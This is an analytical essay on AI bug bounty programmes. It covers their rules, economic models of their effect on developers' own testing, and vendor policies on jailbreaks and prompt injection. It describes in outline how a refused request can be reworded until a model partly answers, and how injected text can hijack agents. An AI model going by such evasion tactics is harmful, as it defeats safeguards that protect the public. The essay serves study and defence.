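# Bug bounty programmes for AI systems and their effects on developer safety practice

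## How bug bounties work, and how they were extended to AI systems

A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer of money to outsiders who find and report a failure in a product. Software companies have offered bounties for decades. Netscape opened an early programme in 1995 for the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Since 2023, several large AI developers have offered them too. They pay for ordinary security flaws in their websites and apps, and for attacks that take over an AI agent (a model that acts on a user's behalf, for instance by browsing the web). Some programmes also pay for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent.

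Bug bounties are easily confused with vulnerability disclosure policies and red teaming. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a company's published rules for reporting flaws to it, with no promise of payment. Red teaming is testing by people commissioned to make a system fail, who may work inside or outside the company. Bounty hunters work without a commission, choose their own targets, and are paid only if the company accepts their reports.

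### One report, from scope to disclosure

A bug bounty programme's published rules set a range of rewards and the programme's scope, which is the list of products and kinds of failure the company accepts reports about. They usually also contain a safe harbour, a conditional promise not to take legal or account action against people who test in good faith. Under the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, which runs on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, hunters may interact only with their own accounts unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. If they come across confidential data, they must stop, report it at once and delete their copies. A hunter who uses threats to get a response loses the safe harbour's protection.

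A hunter might log in to a website, open one of her own invoices and notice the invoice number in the page's address. She changes a digit, and the server sends her a stranger's invoice. Flaws of this type are common. She stops there and writes a report that identifies the page, lists her steps, and describes what she saw and what an attacker could do with it. Reporting forms differ a lot in how much detail they require. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. They counted 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and 53 on the form for ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Hunters wanted short forms, but the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to judge them properly.

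The company then triages the reports, sorting them into valid, duplicate, out of scope and worthless. Triage can eliminate nearly all of them. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-week programme that offered awards for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Nine of the 295 submissions won an award. The invoice report passes triage because an employee repeats the steps, gets the same result, and finds no earlier report of the problem.

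Someone then rates the flaw's severity. OpenAI starts from Bugcrowd's public severity scale but may change a rating for likelihood or impact at its "sole discretion", and it explains the change to the hunter if the rating goes down. An engineer repairs the flaw by adding a check that the person asking for an invoice owns it. Repeating the original steps now produces an error message, which confirms that the repair worked. The company then pays the hunter. OpenAI also promises public credit, but only to the first person who reports a given flaw and if the report leads to a change in code or configuration.

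The last step is disclosure, which the hunter wants to make while the company wants time to fix the flaw. The usual compromise in security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the hunter tells the company first and the public learns of the flaw after the company has had enough time to fix it. OpenAI asks hunters to keep details confidential until its security team releases them, which it aims to do within 90 days.

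The procedure depends on everyone involved agreeing that a stranger could read the invoice, should not have been able to, and no longer can.

### What changes when the product is a model

In another invented example, the same hunter asks the company's chatbot for help making a dangerous toxin, and the model refuses. She rewords the request and sends the new version three times. The model refuses the first two times and gives part of an answer the third time.

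When the employee on triage repeats the hunter's steps, the model may refuse. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different output. The hunter has therefore found wording that works on only a share of attempts. OpenAI (2026) set a minimum success rate in the rules of the separate public bounty for safety problems it opened in March. The programme covers prompt injection, in which a third party places text in material an AI system reads and the system obeys that text as an instruction. A report of an agent hijacked in this way counts only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time.

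Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. An attack that works one time in ten falls far below it, yet an attacker who makes ten independent tries has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Checking whether an attack meets the threshold can also take many more than ten tries. Six successes in ten would be above the threshold, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

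One bad answer from an AI system may not be worth reporting. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that everybody expects machine-learning models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email, for example, is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails might not change much. A report that describes an easy way round the filter is valuable. There are also failures that a developer cannot accept even once. To sort these cases, Cattell and colleagues propose the word "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". This is sensible, but it requires a company to write down what its model is for before anyone can show that it has failed.

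An event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 tested this definition. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer. A panel that included the model's safety staff judged whether each report showed a violation of the model's documentation. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the participant had shown one instance of a known kind of failure without evidence that it was systematic.

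The panel changed its rules as it went. During the first day it added a $50 reward for interesting single prompts, alongside the $500 reward for systematic failures. Participants mass-produced jailbreaks to collect the $50, so at the end of that day the panel stopped paying it for jailbreaks. Our hunter's toxin prompt might have earned $50 for part of the first day, but it would have earned nothing on the second. One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated first by the refusals and then by the rule change, but he learned to collect evidence of general failure and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe that he would have given up without the early $50 payments. This is one man's story, told by the people who paid him, so I consider it weak evidence about incentives. The flood of single prompts is stronger evidence that the rewards influenced what participants submitted.

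A single prompt that gets a forbidden answer is anecdotal evidence of a flaw, so some developers pay only for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic defines these as general techniques that reliably get forbidden answers whatever the question. Finding one is closer to showing a systematic failure.

The toxin answer does not show the company what to repair. The engineer with the invoice problem added one check, but here Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose as possible fixes. A company can also adjust a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Any of these changes may block the hunter's wording but not a similar one, or may also block harmless chemistry questions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the difficulty arises because data shape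 these models, whereas a programmer's logic shapes ordinary software. As a result, it says, the models' weaknesses are often hard to pin down but can still be easy to exploit.

OpenAI says it keeps model behaviour out of its security bounty because such problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google has similarly said that they need long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they argue that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he knows the work and also has a stake in it. The disagreement may be partly about where the fix is made, since updating a classifier in front of a model is a smaller job than changing the model's own behaviour.

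A report can be resolved by changing a model's documentation. At DEF CON, OLMo's documentation could be read as supporting its use for legal advice, but a participant with a background in policy research showed that some of the legal advice it readily gave was wrong or made up. The panel accepted the report and edited the documentation to rule out legal advice, but the model's behaviour did not change. While handling other reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter in a more permissive way than expected, so some apparent failures of the model were partly due to the set-up.

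Developers also disagree about whether unwanted text is a flaw. A stranger's invoice is private whoever looks at it, but whether an answer about chemistry is harmful can depend on who asks and why. McGregor and colleagues also found things that were illegal or taboo in one culture but acceptable in another. Rules can differ even within one company. Both of OpenAI's public bounties exclude jailbreaks, but a private programme offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of the company's biological safeguards.

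Disclosure is also harder, because a jailbreak may work on several developers' models, whereas the invoice flaw exists on one company's server and disappears when the company fixes it. Longpre and colleagues note that recipients do not by default pass reports on, so the finder has to contact each affected company herself. If she publishes the jailbreak after the first company fixes its model, she may give readers a method that still works on the others.

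### From the first proposals to the first programmes

The idea of paying people who report AI failures is older than any of the products above. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how people might misuse AI and how to prevent it, asked whether existing software bounties would cover AI, and whether anyone should expect or encourage AI vendors to pay for exploits specific to AI. It also asked whether governments or charities could pay where a vendor would not or could not, as with free machine-learning software that no company sells.

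Two years later, Brundage and colleagues (2020) recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". They argued that outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them, so much of the work fell to journalists and civil society groups, and users who noticed a problem took it to the press or social media. A bounty would give outsiders a reason to go to the developer directly.

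Brundage and colleagues attached many reservations to the recommendation. They warned against perverse incentives. For example, a badly specified bounty could draw people into the wrong work and so harm the supply of talent. They thought the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance about any system. They also said the analogy with software security was imperfect, and suggested that a developer might sometimes pay for a report it couldn't act on, because accurate documentation is useful to users in itself. The legal-advice report at DEF CON fits that description fairly well.

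A follow-up, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), appeared in the same year that Twitter ran a bounty for bias in its image-cropping algorithm. It added that bounties do not shift the burden away from developers, who should also put more resources into finding problems before release. This is a recommendation, and developers may not follow it once outsiders are looking for problems on their behalf.

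OpenAI tried something close to a safety bounty when it released ChatGPT. Under the official rules of its *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), users could submit problematic outputs from 30 November to 31 December 2022, and three OpenAI employees would judge the entries. The criteria favoured risks that could arise in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", new insights, and ideas for gathering feedback from more kinds of people, so a clever jailbreak had no particular advantage. Later accounts report more than 1,500 submissions and $20,000 in credits for OpenAI's API. The rules seem more reliable on the prize money, and they allow at most twenty prizes of $500 each, or $10,000 in total. OpenAI reportedly found little in the entries that its own red teams had not already noticed.

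OpenAI's first proper bug bounty followed on 11 April 2023 (Fortune, 2023), offering from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones. More than 4,500 researchers signed up, and by mid-June the programme had accepted 50 vulnerabilities at an average of about $786 each, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. That comes to roughly $39,000 in total. From early on, OpenAI excluded problems with the model's behaviour from the programme, so these figures concern the software around the model and are almost no evidence about the model itself.

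In 2024 Anthropic announced a different kind of programme, which rewarded jailbreaks. Invited participants tested a safeguard system that Anthropic had not yet deployed, and could earn up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk domain. Because Anthropic chose the participants and the target was unreleased, the programme was about halfway between a bounty and red teaming. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute have since called such programmes a potentially useful strategy, comparing them to the way disclosure makes ordinary software more secure.

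### Perception, participation and internal effort

How far that comparison holds depends on how the programmes affect beliefs, bounty hunters and developers. Evidence about one of these effects is little help in judging the others.

A count of accepted reports does not show how often a model fails, because it leaves out the number of attempts. Four successes in a hundred attempts and four in a million would mean very different failure rates, and a count of zero may only mean that nobody skilled took part. Calculating a failure rate also requires a record of unsuccessful attempts. The software at the DEF CON event kept such a record by logging every prompt and output, so participants could not mislead the panel by showing only the model's failures. If a company announces how many jailbreaks hunters found, readers will probably take the number as a sign of how safe the model is, but a log of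 prompts cannot show what they actually conclude.

Payment records give only partial evidence about participation. They show how many reports arrive at a given reward, from which one can estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward. They don't show people's motives or include anyone who looked at the rules and left. Surveys and interviews can reveal motives, but only those of people who agree to answer. The people missing from this evidence may matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in the subject of one of OpenAI's biological bounties, but thought that signing a non-disclosure agreement was "a lot to ask".

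Internal safety effort, meaning the staff, money and time a developer spends on finding and fixing failures itself, is the hardest of the three to observe. A bounty might let a company cut its own testing, since outsiders now do some of it and charge only for results. It might equally create work, because someone must reproduce and rate each valid report and fix the cause. A rising number of reports is consistent with either. Researchers can use an economic model to work out when a company would cut back, and a developer's records to see what it changed after particular reports. To measure the effect, they would have to compare the developer's spending with what it would have spent without the bounty.

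## Economic models: does a bounty replace a developer's own testing?

A company that pays outsiders only for results may cut its own testing, but a bounty also gives it reasons to test more. One report can lead staff to a class of similar flaws they had not known to look for, and the company may have to pay for every flaw they leave in the product.

Both arguments are reasonable, so the answer depends on how large the various costs are.

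### What a leftover flaw costs

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a flaw that nobody reports eventually costs the firm L in damage, lawsuits and lost customers. Once the firm offers a bounty, hunters find any flaw left in the product with probability q. Each find costs the firm k, which covers the reward, triage, repair and embarrassment. The expected cost of leaving one flaw in the product is then

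(1 − q)L + qk

Without a bounty, and assuming nobody reports flaws for free, the cost is L. With or without a bounty, a firm that considers only its own finances would spend at most the corresponding cost on having staff find and fix the flaw first.

Suppose L is $100,000 and q is 0.5. If k is $25,000, the bounty lowers the cost of a leftover flaw from $100,000 to $50,000 + $12,500 = $62,500. Having staff find and fix such flaws at $80,000 each made sense before the bounty but no longer does. If k is $105,000, a leftover flaw costs $50,000 + $52,500 = $102,500, so the firm should spend slightly more on its own search than before. The bounty changes the cost of a leftover flaw by q(k − L), so if q stays fixed, it weakens the case for internal search when k is below L and strengthens it when k is above L.

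In the second position, each find costs the firm more than the flaw would have, so the bounty loses money. A firm might still run one because customers or regulators expect it. But a firm that adopts a bounty purely to save money must have k below L, and by this calculation it is always better off doing less internal search.

The formula takes the cost of searching as given, so it leaves out the argument about classes of flaw. Suppose a hunter's report shows staff where to look, and the cost of finding and fixing each similar flaw drops from $80,000 to $20,000. The firm will now search for them, even though the bounty has reduced the value of finding each one from $100,000 to $62,500. A bounty can therefore lead to more internal search even while it lowers the value of each flaw found. How often this happens depends on how much one failure reveals about others, which probably differs a lot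 between a web page with a missing identity check and a chatbot whose safeguards fail on a certain wording.

### A race between hunters and attackers

In reality q varies, because hunters search harder for larger rewards and attackers are searching too. In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) model this as a race between the two. A revised version appeared in *Production and Operations Management* in 2026.

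The players in the model are a software vendor, expert hunters, less expert hunters and attackers. The vendor first chooses a release date, a bounty for severe flaws and a smaller one for minor flaws. The others then decide how hard to search. In the main case, experts and attackers look only for severe flaws and the less expert hunters look for minor ones. Only the first person to find a severe flaw gains from it. A hunter who finds it first gets the bounty and some reputation, while an attacker gets the proceeds of crime and leaves the vendor with the cost of a breach.

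In the model, the vendor does more of its own testing by delaying release, and has no other way to put more work into safety. Delay lowers the probability that a severe flaw remains, with diminishing returns. It also lowers the value of the launch, by a larger amount with each further delay.

The best bounty for a severe flaw, for a given release date, is

p = ½[C + (c₁/c₂)W − r] − ½ · c₁(m + n)(m + n − 1)/(mK)

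Here C is the vendor's loss from a breach, W is the attacker's gain, and r is the value of reputation to a hunter. There are n expert hunters and m attackers, with search costs c₁ and c₂ respectively, and K is the probability that a severe flaw remains at release. The bounty rises with the vendor's loss and the attacker's gain. Each extra dollar's worth of reputation lets the vendor cut the bounty by 50 cents. The bounty is also lower when K is small, because a reward that hunters are unlikely to collect gives them little reason to search.

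Gal-Or and colleagues prove that a vendor earns more with a bounty programme than without one whenever the programme is feasible, meaning that the vendor's best bounty is above zero and that hunters and attackers both have some chance of winning. The vendor gains because it replaces some breaches with smaller payments to hunters. For private programmes, they find that the vendor should invite fewer experts than there are attackers, because each additional rival lowers a hunter's chance of winning and so her willingness to work. Their formula gives about five experts for ten attackers.

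Gal-Or and colleagues also prove that a vendor with a bounty releases its software earlier than it would without one. In their model, the vendor tests by delaying release, so the model predicts that a bounty replaces some of the vendor's own testing. In the April 2024 version of the paper, they wrote that vendors release "earlier, albeit with more potential vulnerabilities". They warned of moral hazard, meaning that vendors might rush products out because they expect hunters to catch the flaws later.

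The journal version is much more cautious. Gal-Or and colleagues now say that bounties lead to earlier release only under certain conditions in the model, and they present bounties as a complement to strong internal testing. They add that slow patching can overturn the result, and that it weakens if worthless reports overload triage or if a late launch costs little. However, the baseline equations don't show that bounties and internal testing are complements. That claim seems to rest on the fact that real firms do both, but a firm can do both and still test less than it would without a bounty.

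The replacement result also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. At the upper limit of the feasible range, the bounty formula gives exactly C, so a feasible programme always pays less for a severe flaw than a breach would cost. The baseline assumes that sorting reports is free, so k is just the bounty. In the terms of the invented example, these assumptions guarantee that k is below L.

The article by Gal-Or and colleagues is a theoretical model without data, so it is not evidence that bounties make software safer. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of higher rewards at Google, cites it as theory. The proof concerns the vendor's profit and leaves out users' losses. With a bounty, attackers win a smaller share of the races, but more flaws remain at release. Gal-Or and colleagues also summarise a model by Zhou, Ma and Feng that includes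 users and finds that a bounty does not always raise total welfare.

### When the firm searches too

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026) models internal effort more directly, because it includes the firm's own staff in the search. The firm and a population of hackers compete to find a single flaw. Each searcher's chance of finding it first is their effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a constant for how hard the flaw is to find. Each hacker knows what misusing the flaw would be worth to them, and reports it only if the reward is at least as large.

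A bounty therefore leads some hackers who would not have searched for flaws to search and report what they find, and some who would have attacked to report instead. Those with the most to gain from an attack still attack. If the firm benefits mainly from would-be attackers reporting flaws, a bounty can be worthwhile even when hackers are worse than its own staff at finding them.

In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a firm that offers a bounty has two reasons to cut its own search for flaws. Its staff are less likely to find a flaw first when more people are looking, and an outsider finding it first does less harm when many of those outsiders want a reward instead of a ransom. The firm also has a reason to keep searching, because every flaw its staff find first saves a payout. Zhou and Hui prove that the firm still searches enough for the overall probability of misuse to fall. Under these assumptions,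 less internal testing doesn't necessarily make the product less safe.

In this model, if a firm's staff are inefficient compared with hackers, the firm searches more than is best for society, because it works to avoid payouts that only move money from one party to another. If its staff are efficient, it searches too little, because it ignores the effort its work would save everyone else. AI developers can probably search their own models more efficiently than outsiders can, since they can see the logs, switch off the filters and send as many prompts as they like. If so, this result suggests that they will search too little.

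Neither baseline includes the cost of sorting bad reports from good ones. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds this cost to Gal-Or's race, along with the rules that bounty platforms have introduced against floods of AI-written reports, such as deposits and demands for a working demonstration. These rules burden hunters but not attackers, who never use the platform.

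In the paper's numerical example, stricter rules cut the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. If triage costs nothing, the vendor's expected costs rise by about 9 percent, because attackers face fewer rivals. At the heaviest triage burden in the main example, they fall by about 16 percent. These percentages come from parameters chosen for illustration, so the useful result is that stricter rules can either raise or lower the vendor's expected costs.

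The result also makes it harder to define internal effort. A bounty creates triage work for staff, but dismissing worthless reports doesn't uncover flaws. A developer could therefore expand its security team after launching a bounty and still have fewer people looking for flaws than before.

### Perverse incentives inside the firm

Gal-Or and colleagues mention a rough estimate that running a bounty programme for a year costs less than hiring two more software engineers. A manager could easily take this as a reason not to hire them. Katie Moussouris, who helped launch the US Defense Department's Hack the Pentagon bounty, warned in Dark Reading's *A Bug Bounty Reality-Check* that starting a programme too early can backfire. She thinks a company should usually learn to find vulnerabilities itself first.

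Staff may respond to a bounty even if their manager doesn't. Gal-Or and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Zhou and Hui of the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software. After it began, in-house contributors reported fewer bugs and did less other work. The suggested reasons were competition from outsiders and fewer chances to learn things from one task that would help with another. This is evidence for replacement, but I would be careful about applying it to AI companies. Outside sponsors fund that bounty, so the projects could not save money on payouts by finding flaws first, as a developer that pays its own rewards can.

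The company that pays for a flaw usually also decides how severe it is, so it has a reason to rate the flaw low. Gal-Or and colleagues note that hunters will anticipate this. If hunters expect one severe flaw in five to be downgraded, they will search as though the reward and the gain in reputation were a fifth smaller. Downgrading therefore saves the company money on current reports but reduces how much hunters search in future.

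The savings from tighter rules are also easier to detect than the damage. Oyama and colleagues calculate that a vendor in their example needs about 13 recorded events to detect the drop in valid reports, but about 112 to detect the rise in breaches. Each remaining hunter's chance of winning a race also rises from about 1.7 to 2.3 percent, so anyone who judges the programme by the success of its active hunters will think it is going well.

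### Testing the assumptions on AI systems

Zhou and Hui assume that the firm bears the full loss from a breach, which removes the usual reason for firms to spend too little on security. That assumption is doubtful even for ordinary software. *Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort* (2021), a white paper advocating a publicly useful bounty fund, states that end users bear the entire cost of vulnerabilities. The assumption seems even more doubtful for AI, because if someone uses a jailbroken model to injure a stranger, the developer may pay for little or none of the harm.

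Suppose that a flaw does $100,000 of harm but the developer bears only $20,000 of it. If the chance that the bounty finds a leftover flaw, q, is 0.5 and the developer's cost per find, k, is $25,000, a leftover flaw costs the developer an average of $22,500 with a bounty and $20,000 without one. The bounty strengthens the case for internal search by only $2,500, so the developer would still refuse to spend $30,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm. It would also have no financial reason to offer the bounty, because each find costs it $25,000 and saves it $20,000. If it lowered the reward until k was $5,000, the bounty would save it money. But a leftover flaw would then cost it only $12,500, which makes the case for internal search weaker than with no bounty. So a developer that bears little of the harm may find a bounty attractive only when it is cheap enough to replace internal work.

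Both baseline models also assume that finding a flaw in time is enough to deal with it, but a fix for one jailbreak may leave similar wordings working. If each fix removes only a fifth of a $100,000 risk, finding a flaw is worth $20,000 to the developer, whoever finds it, and the calculation is the same as before. The developer then has little reason to look for single jailbreaks, or to pay for them, and more reason to look for a defence against the whole class. Jailbreak reports could lead to a lot of useful internal work if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that a few examples can be enough to build such a defence. Otherwise, most reports would do little more than add to the triage queue.

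The idea of a race between hunters and attackers also fits AI systems poorly. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that an attack alerts the vendor, who then closes the hole to everyone. Someone who uses a jailbreak privately may alert nobody, and any number of people can use the same one. Even in ordinary software, hunters and attackers may not be looking for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite data from the think tank RAND that put the rate at which separate parties found the same vulnerability at under 1 percent over ninety days and about 40 percent over fourteen years. With so little overlap in the short run, a hunter's find would rarely prevent an attack soon afterwards, so a firm would be wrong to cut its own testing because it had a bounty.

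Hunters may also publish what they find. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that everyone in a bounty programme follows its disclosure rules, because breaking them has legal and reputational consequences. This looks optimistic for jailbreaks, since Longpre and colleagues report that many end up on social media. Zhou and Hui can account for this because they count irresponsible disclosure as misuse. In their terms, someone who values the attention more than the reward is a hacker whom the bounty fails to convert. If a bounty also attracts new people to the search, and some of them publish after the company rejects their reports, the average loss to the developer from an outside find goes up. The developer would then have more reason to find jailbreaks first, though it might equally decide that the bounty was a bad idea.

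### Observations that would separate the predictions

The number of bug reports is consistent with either prediction, even after a reward increase. Wang and colleagues, for example, count the bugs that outsiders reported to Google, but these counts don't show what Google's staff would have found without outside help. To tell the predictions apart, researchers would need a developer's internal records of who found each flaw, when they found it, and what class it belonged to, along with the hours staff spent on searching and on triage.

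If bounties replace internal effort, the hours staff spend searching for flaws should fall after a bounty launches for products in scope relative to those out of scope, and testing periods before release should get shorter. Staff would probably find fewer flaws too, but this is a worse measure because it also happens when bounty hunters find flaws first. If bounties add to internal effort, staff should find several flaws of the same class after an outside report, and hunters should then find fewer flaws of that class. Both patterns could appear together if staff do less routine searching but follow up more on outside reports.

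Comparing companies with and without bounties is much less informative. Zhou and Hui count major breaches at large companies and find that breaches fell from nine in 2019 to eight during the COVID-19 outbreak at firms with bounties, and rose from 71 to 97 at firms without them. But companies that take Moussouris's advice build up their own testing before they launch a bounty, so they would look more careful than other companies even if the bounty had made each of them slightly less careful.

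A better test would be whether staff at a single developer spent more or fewer hours searching for bugs after its reward changed. A higher reward attracts more hunters, which gives staff less reason to search, but the developer also pays more for each bug that outsiders find, which gives staff more reason to search. We can't tell from the models which effect is larger.

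## Published rules: which AI failures developers pay for

Many developers publish the rules of their bug bounties, and these show which failures they will pay outsiders to find. Developers rarely publish how many hours their own staff spend looking for flaws.

### A survey of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) carried out what they describe as the first systematic study of how disclosure policies treat AI failures, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. The companies ranged from developers of large models to sellers of data science software. The researchers searched for a policy for each company on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 documents, some of them just a contact address. They then studied the 48 policies that explicitly mentioned AI failures,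 along with archived versions that showed how the rules had changed. They compared the policies with 320 incidents from the public AI Incident Database and with academic papers on AI security.

The researchers found no reporting channel at 36 percent of the 264 vendors. Forty percent ran a bug bounty, 16 percent had a vulnerability disclosure policy without payment, and 8 percent gave only a contact address. Only 8 percent of large-model developers lacked a channel, compared with 68 percent of data science and machine-learning platforms.

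Only 18 percent of vendors mentioned AI risks in their policies, but the others may still act on reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, does not mention AI failures in its policy but has fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Piao and colleagues found only seven vendors that explicitly refused all AI reports. At most other companies, a hunter who finds an AI flaw has to report it to find out whether the company will act on it.

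The vendors that do mention AI failures differ a lot in how they treat each kind. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies put a failure in or out of scope, and these are some of the results:

| Kind of failure | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing limits on what a user may do | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
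| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and they are probably biased because a vendor has more reason to mention hallucinations if it wants to stop people reporting them. Three of the 11 vendors that mention jailbreaks accept them, but this doesn't reliably indicate what the vendors that don't mention them would do.

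### Vendors' reasons for excluding failures

The most common reason for excluding a failure, given by eight vendors, was that it had no demonstrable impact on security. Seven described the behaviour as expected, five said they could not reproduce such failures consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem. GitHub, for example, accepts a low risk in exchange for a more usable product.

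Google's 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, so its effect on users is hard to assess. Second, Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw. Third, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case preventing all of them may be impossible.

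Duplicate reports are harder to identify for chatbot failures than for ordinary software bugs. If two hunters report that they can read a stranger's invoice by changing a number, an engineer can see that the same missing check is responsible. But two different wordings that get a chatbot to describe a toxin may exploit one weakness or two, and the company might learn which only when a fix blocks one wording but not the other. A rule that pays only the first reporter would then be unfair to somebody, whichever way the company decided.

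Google also said that reports can be hard to reproduce. When its staff cannot get a reported result, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, someone who tried a hundred times would still have about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it.

These difficulties don't fully explain which failures vendors exclude. Prompt injection has most of the same problems. It works only some of the time, attackers can keep rewording it, and a fix for one version may not stop the next. Yet 10 of the 14 vendors that mention prompt injection accept reports of it.

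Whether developers pay for a failure seems to depend mainly on who it harms. A prompt injection can turn a user's own agent against her, whereas a jailbreak usually gives the person who wrote it something they wanted. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's AI assistant, typically pays nothing for a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Vendors also nearly always accept reports of model extraction, which harms the vendor itself.

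This pattern fits the economic models, because a developer may lose little when a failure harms strangers. A simpler possible explanation is that security teams wrote the rules and kept to the kinds of harm they already knew how to judge. Piao and colleagues studied documents, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

Microsoft typically does not pay for a category of flaw while it is "actively investigating broad mitigations" for that category. This makes sense if staff already have enough examples and are building a defence against the whole category, because another example would add little. It also gives outsiders less reason to look for flaws in a category that Microsoft knows about but has not yet dealt with. Outsiders cannot check how much work the investigation involves.

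The other exclusion appears in Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, which apply across its programmes. Microsoft generally pays nothing for a flaw that it resolves by changing only the product's documentation. The DEF CON report about legal advice led the panel to edit the OLMo model's documentation, so it would probably have earned nothing under this rule.

### Reported incidents are mostly about content

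Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the public incidents involving vendors in their sample, but only 5 percent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention to model theft and to adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misjudge them), but these accounted for less than 10 percent of incidents.

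This mismatch is weaker evidence of misplaced priorities than it looks. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports and public submissions, so it contains many visible, newsworthy failures. A data leak that a company quietly fixes, or a model theft that nobody notices, may never appear in it. Bounties are also most useful for failures that would otherwise stay hidden. If thousands of users have already seen a chatbot give a false answer about an election, the developer does not need to pay someone to discover it.

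A gap remains because a content failure can be hard to notice when spread over many conversations. One user who gets a slightly worse answer because of her name has no way to know that other people get better ones. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors at least track these problems through dedicated reporting forms and monitoring, and share data with outside researchers, but they don't recommend that every vendor pay for such reports.

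Eight of the vendors studied, including OpenAI, had a separate route, such as a form or an email address, for reporting AI problems that their main policy did not cover, but none paid for these reports. Hunters who need the money will therefore look for other problems, and most reports sent this way will come from people annoyed or worried enough to write in for free.

The archived policies show that most of these rules are new. Tripadvisor made the first AI-related change in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its bounty. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, and at least twenty did so in 2024. Because the rules are so new, they may change again soon. Nubank, a Brazilian bank in the sample, described its exclusion of applications built on language models as temporary.

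### The main programmes in late 2026

The largest developers now offer substantial rewards, but for different kinds of failure. OpenAI raised the top reward in its security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 (*Security on the path to AGI*). Its public safety bounty pays much less, with a maximum of $7,500 when it opened in March 2026, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. In July, OpenAI (2026) made a temporary biology bounty continuing and raised its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

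Anthropic's continuing jailbreak programme has a similar target. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants try to get past the safeguard classifiers on Anthropic's most advanced deployed model. Anthropic gives them free access to a version of the model and a set of harmful biological questions, and pays them according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

Google set up a separate reward programme for AI products in October 2025, announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). According to SecurityWeek, the programme pays the most for attacks that change a victim's account or data in one of Google's flagship products. The top base reward is $20,000, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, multipliers can raise it to $30,000.

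The best comparison for Meta and xAI is in the July 2025 safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers. The index compared seven developers' bounties for model failures. It described Meta's bounty as restricted to privacy and security problems, and listed no bounty at xAI. Because the comparison was about model failures, xAI may still have paid for ordinary security flaws. Dashes in the table mark terms the index does not give.

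| Programme | Scope | Top reward | Who may enter | Secrecy terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Non-disclosure agreement, which covers jailbreaks even after a fix |
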